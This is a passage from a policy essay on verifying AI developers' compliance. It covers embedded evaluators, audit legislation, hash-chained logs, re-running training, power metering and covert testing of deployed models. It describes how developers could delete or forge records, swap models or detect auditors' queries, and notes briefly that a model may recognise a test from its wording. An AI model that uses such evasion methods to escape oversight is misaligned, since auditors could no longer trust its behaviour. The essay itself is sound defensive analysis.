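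The policy writer Anton Leicht wants the US government to place independent evaluators, rather than officials, inside AI companies. A few people from an organization such as METR, which tests AI models, would join the company's Slack channels, look through its logs and talk to its executives. They would have little authority, but could call someone in government who had more. Leicht argues that sending officials would involve the state too closely in private business, and that staff would speak less freely around them. He would prefer a law, but thinks a phone call from the White House would be enough to start, because companies currently avoid defying the administration. This arrangement could begin quickly, but a company could withdraw from it soon after the political pressure eased.

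### After an incident or on a fixed date

Leicht would also use these evaluators to investigate incidents. Brundage and colleagues also want reviews after serious incidents and major releases, in addition to periodic audits and automated monitoring. A review after an incident can examine records while they are recent, but it won't happen if the company hides the incident.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that federal examiners test each large developer's models and inspect its safety practices, mostly on a schedule. A standing team would oversee each company, as Federal Reserve staff do at the largest American banks. An incident report or a whistleblower could lead to an extra examination "for cause".

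Developers would also report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, and report any important change within four business days. Barring public holidays, that is at most six calendar days, so a measurement kept for 15 days would survive for at least nine more after the report arrived. A regulator that acted immediately could still save the measurement, unless the developer had already deleted it.

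Congress has concentrated on scheduled audits. In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. Under the draft, large developers would hire licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to audit them twice a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office adds that developers would have to give these auditors "sufficient access" to company materials.

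In July the two turned this part of the draft into a bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verification organization to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. These assessments would take place at least every six months, according to the website PolicyRisk.

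Most logs are kept for much less than the six months between assessments. If a violation happened on a random day, a log kept for 30 days would still exist at the next assessment 16 percent of the time, and a log kept for 90 days about half the time. Scheduled audits are therefore better suited to checking written policies than logs.

The bill's access rules may matter more than its schedule. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says that verifiers would have access to unredacted materials and records "at any time". If regulators interpret that phrase broadly, a verifier could request the previous night's logs on any day of the year. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

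Both ARI's plan and the bill apply only to developers that have started training a model using more than about 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Neither would cover a developer whose largest run was the one in the opening example. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the bill was before a House committee in September. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Would inspectors leak secrets?

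Developers' most obvious objection is that inspectors will see valuable secrets and might leak them. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, critics from the industry attack the Great American AI Act's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data.

Brundage and colleagues propose a form of managed access. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, with only part of the team seeing the most sensitive material. AI tools could summarize documents that the company won't show to outsiders. Auditors could also test models inside a secure computing environment that prevents the model from leaking and the company from watching the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

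These protections take time to set up. If a company starts building a secure room only when inspectors arrive, the delay gives it the same warning as a notice period. A law that allowed surprise visits would have to make developers prepare and test the room, the devices and the confidentiality agreements beforehand.

Whole-Lab Inspection gives up most of this protection, since Chinese inspectors would read American companies' messages and American inspectors would read Chinese companies' messages. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal these secrets easily, because employees move between companies and post breakthroughs on Slack, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks. That may be true of research ideas today, but the argument gets weaker as companies improve their security. An inspector who can read a company's internal logs may also learn how it watches for intruders.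 Baker notes that states accepted inspectors close to their nuclear secrets, so they might accept them in data centers if engineers develop inspection methods that reveal very little.

### Are there enough skilled inspectors?

Leicht thinks the US government currently lacks the expertise to do this work and that independent evaluators have it, but he concedes that there are too few of them. METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, but he considers it unreasonable to rely on a single organization.

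ARI disagrees about who should lead. It argues that the government can build the expertise if Congress grants special hiring and pay powers, and that a shortage of staff time will come before a shortage of skill. Private verifiers could then take over some routine work, while the government kept doing some examinations in every field to keep its own staff competent. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the federal center that licenses the auditors, along with higher pay for technical experts.

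Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of using AI systems as auditors. An AI could examine a large volume of records, and inspectors could wipe its memory afterwards, which they can't do with a person. It is still uncertain whether such a system would be reliable enough, especially if the company had planted material to mislead it.

While skilled inspectors are scarce, there is good reason to start with surprise visits. A permanent team ties up its specialists at one company all year, whereas a small traveling team could cover several developers by surprise, and each would have to behave as if it might be inspected next.

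### Records held elsewhere

The records inspectors need may be in another country or on a cloud company's computers. A cloud provider's own usage records can help, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that each provider sees only its own customers. If a developer split a training run between providers or countries, no single provider's records would show the whole run.

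Ansari reports that software can recognize AI training from power and network use with 95 percent accuracy, but only where customers aren't trying to hide it. Chip features that measure computing directly would help more, but they could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

Whole-Lab Inspection partly avoids the problem because its inspectors use the company's own systems and can read anything an employee could open, wherever it is stored. The FRONTIER Act's right of access to records might work similarly. Either approach fails if the company keeps a project on a separate system without telling the inspectors.

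### Would resident inspectors go soft?

People who share an office with the company they oversee may come to sympathize with it, or hope to work there. Leicht admits that embedded evaluators would have blind spots, even if companies rotated them in and out. But he argues that the danger is greater now, while developers choose whether to admit evaluators at all. An evaluator whose access came from the government could displease the developer without losing that access.

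Inspectors may also see a problem and fail to act on it. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. A resident team at an AI company would need clear rules about when to escalate a concern and to whom.

Private auditors are more tempted to be lenient if the company hires and pays them. This arrangement produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act uses it for the annual audit, though it forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other. Verification organizations would also need a government license, which they could lose if a model they had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. In ARI's final phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another,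 so a stricter report could contradict a lenient one. Unannounced visits by a separate team could provide the same check on resident inspectors.

### The site nobody declared

None of these visits can find evidence at a place that inspectors don't know exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the burden of proof for negative claims among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements. No number of clean inspections can fully prove a country's claim that it has no hidden data centers, though finding just one such center would disprove it.

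Most proponents say inspectors should track the chips. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could compare those companies' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites and investigate where the rest went. A proposal in AI Frontiers would also use satellite images and electricity data. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because a violator could spread one training run across many modest data centers.

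This is the best available answer, but it works less well for chips sold before a register existed. It also requires cooperation from the countries that make and buy chips. *Who watches the watchers* finds that past agreements among many countries gave inspectors weaker powers than agreements between two. That favors starting with the United States and China, as AI Frontiers proposes, though a hidden site in a third country would then be harder to inspect.

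### The designs compared

| Design | Who inspects | Notice | What triggers a visit | What inspectors may see | Evidence loss it best addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, chip inspections | International inspectors | Short, length unspecified | Random timing; suspicion for undeclared sites | Chips, rooms and exits | Moving or tampering with hardware |
| Scher and Thiergart | International inspectors | Unspecified | Routine checks | Chips, cameras and registers of jobs | Moving hardware; gaps in compute records |
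| Wasil and colleagues | National or international inspectors | Short for visits based on suspicion; none needed for continuous monitoring | Calendar or suspicion | Chips, logs, code and staff | Staging; hidden hardware |
| Baker and colleagues | States or a third party | Unspecified | Regular interviews; outside signs of a hidden cluster | Staff, within an agreed scope; suspected sites | Lost records that people still remember |
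| Brundage and colleagues, AAL-4 | Several independent audit teams | None or short | Regular surprise visits, plus continuous monitoring | Buildings, staff, weights, data and decisions | Alteration and staging |
| AI Frontiers, Whole-Lab Inspection | Inspectors from the rival state | None needed | Permanent presence | Nearly everything, read-only | Routine deletion, if inspectors keep copies |
| Leicht, embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators | None needed | Permanent presence; a government request after an incident | Messages, logs and executives | Routine deletion; records lost after an incident |
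| ARI | Federal examiners, later with private verifiers | Scheduled, with a standing team | Calendar, incident or whistleblower | Models and safety practices | Records lost between an incident and an examination |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors that the developer hires | Scheduled, with access to records at any time | Yearly audit; assessment every six months for the largest developers | Unredacted records | Little for short-lived logs, unless verifiers use their access between assessments |

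## Can records be fixed in advance so that deletion shows?

To let inspectors check whether its logs have been altered, a developer can give an outsider a short digital fingerprint of each record soon after the record is made, before anyone knows which records an inspector will want. If the developer later edits a record, the new version won't match the fingerprint, and if it deletes one, the outsider will hold a fingerprint with no matching record. The fourth and highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues describe depends on logs of this kind.

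### Fingerprints and chains

The fingerprint is a hash, the output of a formula that turns a file of any size into a short string. The most common formula, SHA-256, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to build a second file with the same hash.

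An outsider can therefore hold the hash without learning the developer's secrets, unless the record is short enough to guess. If the record could only say "training" or "not training", for example, an outsider could hash both and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to such a record before hashing it.

A single hash can protect a file, but a log keeps growing, so engineers chain its entries together. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design for controlling AI agents in which each log entry has a sequence number and includes the previous entry's hash. The new entry's hash is computed from that earlier hash, the number and the new content, so it depends on every entry so far.

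A toy formula multiplies the previous fingerprint by 37, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. For example, a log might record the number of chips training each day, in thousands, and start from an agreed fingerprint of 500.

| Day | Chips training (thousands) | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 500 | 503 |
| 2 | 9 | 503 | 620 |
| 3 | 4 | 620 | 944 |
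| 4 | 2 | 944 | 930 |

After day 4, the developer deposits the fingerprint 930 with an outsider. It later removes the entry for day 2 to hide that 9,000 chips were training that day. An inspector who checks the chain finds the break at once, because day 3 lists 620 as the previous fingerprint, but the entry now before it, day 1, has the fingerprint 503.

A more careful developer would rebuild the rest of the chain from 503, changing the value for day 3 to 615 and for day 4 to 757. The forged log would be consistent throughout, and an inspector with no other evidence would accept it. But the outsider holds 930, which doesn't match 757. With three-digit values, the developer could easily find false entries that happen to lead to 930, but with 256-bit values the search would be hopeless.

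In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), researchers tampered with ten-entry logs 500 times by changing, removing and reordering entries and by forging hashes. Their check caught every attempt, but the hashes also depended on a secret key that the simulated attacker didn't have. A developer holds the key to its own log, so the test is better evidence that the check would catch hackers and junior employees than that it would catch a dishonest company.

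*BioFirewall* (2026) explains that the outsider has to hold the number of entries as well as the latest hash, because cutting entries off the end of a chain leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The time between lodgings determines how much recent history could vanish unnoticed, according to *AuthGuard-R* (2026).

In the opening example, a developer that lodged a hash every night would have fixed its records of the training run by February 20, nine days before the regulator's letter. It could use the two weeks' notice to delete those records, but not to edit them without the inspectors noticing.

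A company can still erase personal information from chained records. Under the scheme in *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a fingerprint of each entry's content instead of the content itself. The company can erase the content when its retention period ends and still prove that the entry existed. This would suit conversation logs, although an inspector could no longer read an erased conversation.

### How many records must an inspector check?

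An inspector can check all of a small log. The chip measurements from the opening run would fill at most about 170 gigabytes, which one computer could hash in well under an hour. Checkpoints and network traffic take up far more space, so an inspector would usually check a random sample of those.

Suppose a developer has lodged fingerprints for 1,000 log segments, 20 of which are now missing, and an inspector demands 100 segments chosen at random. Each missing segment has a 90 percent chance of not being chosen. The chance that none of the 20 is chosen is about 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, so the inspector has about an 88 percent chance of discovering that at least one segment is missing.

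That would be enough to deter destruction in the earlier example, where destroying evidence no longer benefited the developer once the regulator could discover it 75 percent of the time. The example assumed that courts treat discovered destruction as proof of the violation.

Sampling is more likely to catch large deletions than small ones. If each segment covers an hour, hiding a 30-day run means removing 720 of the 1,000 segments, and an inspector who samples three has a 98 percent chance of finding a gap. If the developer removes only the hour in which a manager approved the run, an inspector who samples 100 segments has a 10 percent chance of finding the gap.

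A failed disk can also cause a gap. The fingerprint can authenticate a copy of the lost segment from any source. If a former employee has the missing hour on an old laptop, the inspector can hash that copy and see whether it matches, without having to trust the employee. But the fingerprint can't restore the segment if no copy exists, so fingerprints are most useful alongside a legal duty to keep the records themselves.

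### A sealed record can still be false

A hash shows that nobody has changed an entry since the developer lodged it, but the entry may have been false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a program that runs AI agents and records what they do, then made the program write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and the chain passed its check all 28 times.

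Dai and colleagues then kept a second record of the messages passing between the program and the model, outside the program's control. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used program, had been dropping some of the model's actions from its records without anyone tampering with it.

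These runs lasted seven minutes at most, and the researchers controlled the second record. An AI developer often runs both the agent and the model behind it, so the second record would be independent only if someone else kept it.

Auditors distinguish between checking that recorded events happened and checking that the record includes every event. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, apply this distinction to a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's own log can be signed, chained and still incomplete. To check that it lists every email, an auditor has to compare it with the records of the mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a chained log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

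### Re-running part of the training

Inspectors can test whether a training record is true by repeating some of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using the chips to record the evidence for this test during training. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a share of the weights. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the chip, copy its share of the weights to the developer's storage, and save a hash of the copy where the developer can't alter the hash. The timing has to be random because a developer who could predict it could load innocent weights just beforehand.

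Inspectors would later read the hashes on a random sample of chips. For each hash, the developer would have to supply the matching weights and a training transcript (the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints that led to those weights). The inspectors would then re-run parts of the training to check whether the transcript was genuine. If the developer had deleted the model, it couldn't supply the weights that matched the hashes.

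Suppose each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average. As with random visits, the chance of at least one snapshot in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 percent. If the opening run used 10,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips, about 9.5 percent of the developer's chips would hold a snapshot from the run, and checking 24 of the developer's chips at random would give a 90 percent chance of finding one.

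Shavit's own estimate for a run of about this size is 771 chips a year, or about 63 a month. It is higher mainly because he assumes the violator runs its chips at full speed and so needs fewer of them. A snapshot taken before the run passed the legal limit doesn't prove a breach, so his method guarantees this chance only for runs of at least twice the limit he sets. To guarantee it for runs of 10²⁵ operations or more, inspectors would have to set the limit at half that.

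Shavit presented a design but didn't test it. Pausing one chip could hold up every other chip working on the same model, and he gave no measurement of the delay. The chips would also need security features that many of those already sold lacked in 2023.

Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a test that needs less. They found that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and that the effect then fades. Invented checkpoints fail a test based on this effect. If a developer claims to have used certain pages just before saving its ninth checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict those pages noticeably better than the eighth did.

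A dishonest developer might also search for an innocent dataset that could have produced the same model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues propose that developers hash the dataset and use the hash to set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the dataset would then change both, and the new order wouldn't fit the checkpoints.

These tests use about 1.3 percent as much computing as the training itself when applied to 1 percent of the data. That would be about nine hours on the same cluster for the opening run. Re-running any suspicious stretches would require more computing.

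The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. That takes about 1.6 million times less computing than the opening run. The tests exposed transcripts spliced together from two runs, as well as transcripts that overstated how much data the model was trained on. Secret extra data was harder to catch, since inspectors can't test for text they don't know about. A large addition in one stretch of training moved the weights suspiciously far, and re-running that stretch confirmed the addition. But a modest addition to a few stretches would go undetected.

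The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data doesn't exist in advance. This is a serious gap because leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

Several prototypes from 2026 also combine hashes with checks on training. In *OVIG* (2026), the company doing the training commits to its whole sequence of checkpoints before a random draw decides which stretches a committee will re-run. A leaked list like the one KPMG obtained would therefore come too late to be useful. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lets customers re-run blocks of training inside secure hardware, which protects the computation from the machine's operator.

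Such checks have to accept small numerical differences, because chips don't always round numbers in the same way. A developer might be able to hide small changes within that tolerance. *AIBoMGen* (2026) avoids re-running by having a separate platform do the training and sign hashes of the data and the finished model. So far it handles only tasks with tables and images that are far simpler than training a chatbot.

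### Counting the computing that nobody logged

If a developer never logs a training run, the chain of hashes has no missing link. The run shows up only as computing that the logs don't account for, and only if someone measures the developer's total computing independently. The developer could invent a job to fill the gap, but inspectors might then ask to re-run that job.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure hardware that would sign a receipt for each job. A developer could use the receipts to show that its jobs accounted for the full capacity of its data centers and that none belonged to a forbidden run, without revealing what the jobs were.

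Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Ansari is more cautious and says counters built into the chip still need research. One proposed design would take up less than 1 percent of a leading chip's area, but Ansari found no published figure for how much a separate supervising processor would slow the chip down.

Measuring electricity from outside the chip needs less new technology. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Software learned the pattern of permitted work and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

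The model on the chip had only 168 million parameters. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm's threshold with 340 five-second samples. Adding 18 samples of training to them made the software completely miss one kind of hidden training, without any warning that it had stopped working. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the first recording closely, because developers would have an obvious opportunity to stage it.

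A meter for a whole building might also be enough. Chips training a large model alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls as they do. Readings taken for an ordinary electricity bill are too infrequent to show this rhythm, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that two readings a second would be enough. In simulations, five minutes of readings revealed at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them.

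The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step. It escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87 percent of disguised runs. In small training experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much computing. All the power readings came from a simulation, so the next step is a trial in a real data center.

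It is harder to tell from electricity use how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that the energy per operation varies widely with the numbers involved and the way the chip runs. An operator can therefore do its declared work with less energy and use the energy it saves for hidden work.

One such schedule hid operations equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's capacity. On the cluster in the opening example, the same share would be about 1.06 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, enough to hide the entire run. When inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent of capacity, which would be about a seventh of the run. Meters are therefore much more useful combined with re-running than alone.

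Inspectors could also fix a record of everything that enters or leaves a data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The developer stores the traffic and must produce any part the inspectors later ask for. If the developer had misreported 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 random requests would reveal the misreporting 96 percent of the time, however much traffic there was.

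Nobody has built the device yet, and a software simulation of it handled about 39 million bits a second, compared with 100 billion on a typical data center link. A developer could hide data in the wording of a chatbot's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. The device also wouldn't detect a secret training run whose results stayed inside the building.

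### What the cloud provider already knows

Cloud providers can already do some of this counting at little extra cost, because they need the records for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that these records and basic technical data are probably enough to show how much computing a customer used and whether it was training a model. The records and technical data don't show what data the customer trained on or whether it tested the model for dangers. To find that out, the provider would need access to the customer's code and data.

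A provider that rents out chips is a good witness because it has no obvious reason to delete its customer's bills. It is less independent if it has invested in the customer or is part of the same group, and Heim and colleagues note that many leading AI companies run their own data centers or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring providers to file a fingerprint of their usage records every day.

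### What would have helped the inspectors in March?

When the inspectors in the opening example arrived on March 15, each of the following records would have told them something different.

| Record in place before the run | What inspectors could learn on March 15 | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly fingerprints, but measurements deleted after 15 days | The developer once had measurements from those weeks | How much computing the run used |
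| Nightly fingerprints, with the measurements kept | The chips, days and speed that the developer logged | Whether the entries were true |
| Random weight snapshots on the chips | The chips held parts of a model that the developer must explain | What chips without this feature did |
| An outsider's power meter with two readings a second | Training probably took place, and on which days | Which model it was and exactly how large the run was |
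| A cloud provider's bills | The developer rented 10,000 chips for a month | Whether it used them for training or for answering customers |

Only the bills would exist without special preparation, and only if the developer rented its chips. The AI Act doesn't require developers to deposit fingerprints, so someone would have had to set up everything else in the table by January 21, when nobody had a reason to suspect this developer.

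## Can a deployed model be tested without the developer knowing?

A fingerprint of the weights can show that a developer kept a particular model on disk, but not that this model answers the public. To find out what users get, an auditor has to ask the model questions and study its answers. Those answers are evidence too, and a developer can change them in several ways:

- It can connect the auditor to a different model from the one its customers use.
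- It can alter the model once the audit is over.
- It can recognize the auditor's questions and give them special answers.

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with software that detected the standard laboratory test and turned its diesel cars' pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by attaching measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

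An internet company can see queries as they arrive, which makes it easier to recognize the ones that are tests. Japanese regulators used searches of Meta's public Ad Library to judge how many scam ads ran on Facebook and Instagram. According to internal documents described in a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta's staff identified the search terms and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find such ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams that came up. Eventually they found none for four days in a row. Meta denies that this was misleading, since the deleted ads also disappeared from its platforms. Removing those ads did some good, but the searches no longer gave regulators a fair sample of the ads that remained.

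### Testing through ordinary accounts

An auditor who relies only on an interface the company built for audits can't detect a well-prepared deception. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proved this for a company that knows the questions and the pass mark. If some set of answers would pass, the company can return those answers whatever its real system does. If no set would pass, honest companies would fail too, and the test is useless. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the company can falsify those answers as well.

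They propose comparing the audit interface with the one that ordinary users see. They simulated a company whose system gave women a favorable result only 24 percent as often as men, when the rules required at least 80 percent. The company could pass the audit by changing about a third of women's unfavorable results. An auditor who used 127 of 750 queries to check answers against the user interface detected the deception 70 percent of the time, even while guessing each person's gender from a first name with 94 percent accuracy. The auditor has to measure the error rate of these guesses independently, because a company that supplied the figure could overstate it and pass off its changes as bad guesses.

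The comparison fails if the company recognizes the auditor at the user interface too. Auditors need accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts, opened at different times and from different internet addresses, with test questions mixed into ordinary use. The developer gets no notice of such a test and can't delete the answers, because the auditor keeps them. The EU's 2019 regulation on product checks lets authorities buy samples under a cover identity, which seems to allow them to open a chatbot account the same way. Private researchers have no such power and might violate the company's terms of service by doing the same.

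Ordinary accounts can't reach a model that only the developer's staff use, or show what the staff knew. Questions about building weapons also stand out, and a responsible developer may block an account that asks many of them. The model may detect a test from its artificial wording, even if nobody at the company has noticed it. Covert testing therefore works better for checking everyday behavior than for checking the most dangerous abilities.

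### Do two interfaces serve the same model?

Auditors can also use ordinary accounts to check which model is answering. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't work well. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable technical details, such as their size, less than 5 percent of the time. Comparing single answers doesn't work either, because chatbots choose their words partly at random.

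*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares many answers at once. The auditor sends the same prompts to the interface under test and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts how often two answers have the same character in the same position. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 30 percent of positions on average, as do two answers from the interface, but an answer from the trusted copy matches an answer from the interface in only 20 percent. The distance between the two sources is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.20. If both sources used the same model, it would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain the distance, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random piles many times and see how often the piles are as far apart as the real sources.

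With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically had a 77 percent chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model by rounding its numbers or added a hidden watermark to its output. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's openly released Llama models, run by nine providers, and 11 gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's own weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test, but the researchers disclosed this and didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

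A provider may be honest even if a test flags its interface. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose their own settings, such as how random the answers are, and rarely document them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often its own test wrongly reported a different model because of such settings.

| What differed from the expected model | How often the test flagged it | Source |
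|---|---|---|
| A model from another family | 100% | Gao and colleagues |
| Another model from the Llama family | About 75% | Gao and colleagues |
| A fifth of answers came from a compressed copy | About 5%, no better than chance | Cai and colleagues, using the same test |
| A different underlying model | 78% | *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* |
| The same model with slightly more or less randomness | 8% | *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* |
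| The same model told to reason for much more or less time | 61% | *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* |

An auditor could make up for the 5 percent result by collecting more answers. When a fifth of the answers come from another source, the distance that Gao's test measures falls to 4 percent of its full size (one-fifth squared). The auditor would then need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution as reliably as when every answer is substituted. That would still cost less than $25 at the prices Gao and colleagues paid, though newer models and longer answers could cost more. A more serious problem is that Cai and colleagues found the test weak on smaller models even when every answer came from a compressed copy. This conflicts with the earlier results, and it isn't clear why.

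An auditor also can't tell an honest change of settings from a substituted model by collecting more answers, because both produce real differences in the answers. An auditor who sees a difference should ask the provider for its settings and repeat the comparison using a trusted copy of the model with those settings.

Several tests are designed to give auditors more than a yes-or-no answer. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test, covering 16 models from ten families, that is also meant to identify the substitute model and estimate its share of the answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the summaries of a model's reasoning that ordinary users can see. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's test to three unofficial resellers and found that the models one of them sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini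 differed from OpenAI's versions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a provider, because the result covers only the questions asked.

Some interfaces report the probability the model gave to each word. These probabilities depend closely on the weights, and Cai and colleagues judge them the strongest evidence that software alone can provide. But an auditor needs the weights to know what the probabilities should be, and in March 2025 Anthropic's interface didn't report them.

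Secure hardware that proves which model is running would be more reliable. In a trial with a small Llama model, it reduced total output by less than 3 percent when 64 requests ran at once. It helps only if the provider agrees to install it and auditors can check the proof.

### When the model changes after the audit

Brundage and colleagues note that even the result of an honest audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

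Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) calculated how much a company could change its model without contradicting its earlier answers (*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*). Suppose an auditor has checked a lender's decisions on 10 percent of men and 10 percent of women. The auditor could detect changes to those decisions by asking again, but the lender can freely change the other 90 percent. Each group's approval rate can then vary over a range of 90 percentage points, and the gap between the groups over a range of 180, out of a possible 200.

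If the company's model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions, no way of choosing questions works better than a random sample with the same number of people from each group. The proof covers only yes-or-no decisions, but large language models are extremely flexible, so they are unlikely to be easier to audit. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the ability to send questions and read answers.

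Auditors can still detect many changes by asking new questions later. They can save the model's answers on the day of the audit and use Gao's test to compare them with later answers, without a copy of the weights. When Gao and colleagues gave a Llama model a small amount of extra training on computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though its prompts were Wikipedia passages.

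At a dollar a test, checking a model every day would cost $365 a year. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, daily tests of an unchanged model would produce three or four false alarms a year, and the auditor could recheck each one with fresh answers. A real change would be a reason to repeat the safety tests, but not proof of wrongdoing, because developers update their models often and usually for good reasons. If developers also had to announce their updates, an unannounced one would deserve closer attention.

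### Hiding the questions that count

A company that knows which questions count may need to falsify very few answers. If an audit covers 200 men and 200 women, and the gap between their approval rates is one percentage point over the limit, the company can pass by changing two answers. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) make this harder by hiding the 400 questions among, for example, 2,000.

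The company answers all 2,000 questions and gives the auditor a cryptographic commitment to its answers, so it can't change them afterwards. The auditor then retrieves 400 of the answers using encrypted requests, so the company doesn't learn which ones it has released. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of 400 questions. The auditor has already asked a few of the 400 questions through the public interface, and a different answer to one of those exposes the deception.

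Suppose the company wants to hide a gap ten points over the limit, and the auditor has five such check questions, each with an 80 percent chance of escaping the company's notice. In an ordinary audit, the company changes 20 of 400 answers, and the auditor catches it 18 percent of the time. With hidden questions, the company changes 310 of 2,000 answers according to the formula, and the chance of catching it rises to 48 percent. The real improvement could be smaller, because 310 changes are enough to pass the audit 95 percent of the time, but fewer might also be enough.

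In experiments that applied the same formulas to three datasets, hiding the questions often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But when the smaller group was only 8 percent of the data, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 check questions. An auditor can also compare the answers with private knowledge of what they should be, as in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025). With both methods, the company knows it is being audited but not what the auditor is checking.

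### Employee-level access with the logs switched off

When the European Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, its evaluators can have the same access as the developer's employees. Article 2 of the Commission's implementing regulation, in force since August 10, 2026, also lets them inspect and modify the state of the system while interacting with the model. The Commission can set minimum speeds for this access, and the developer must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

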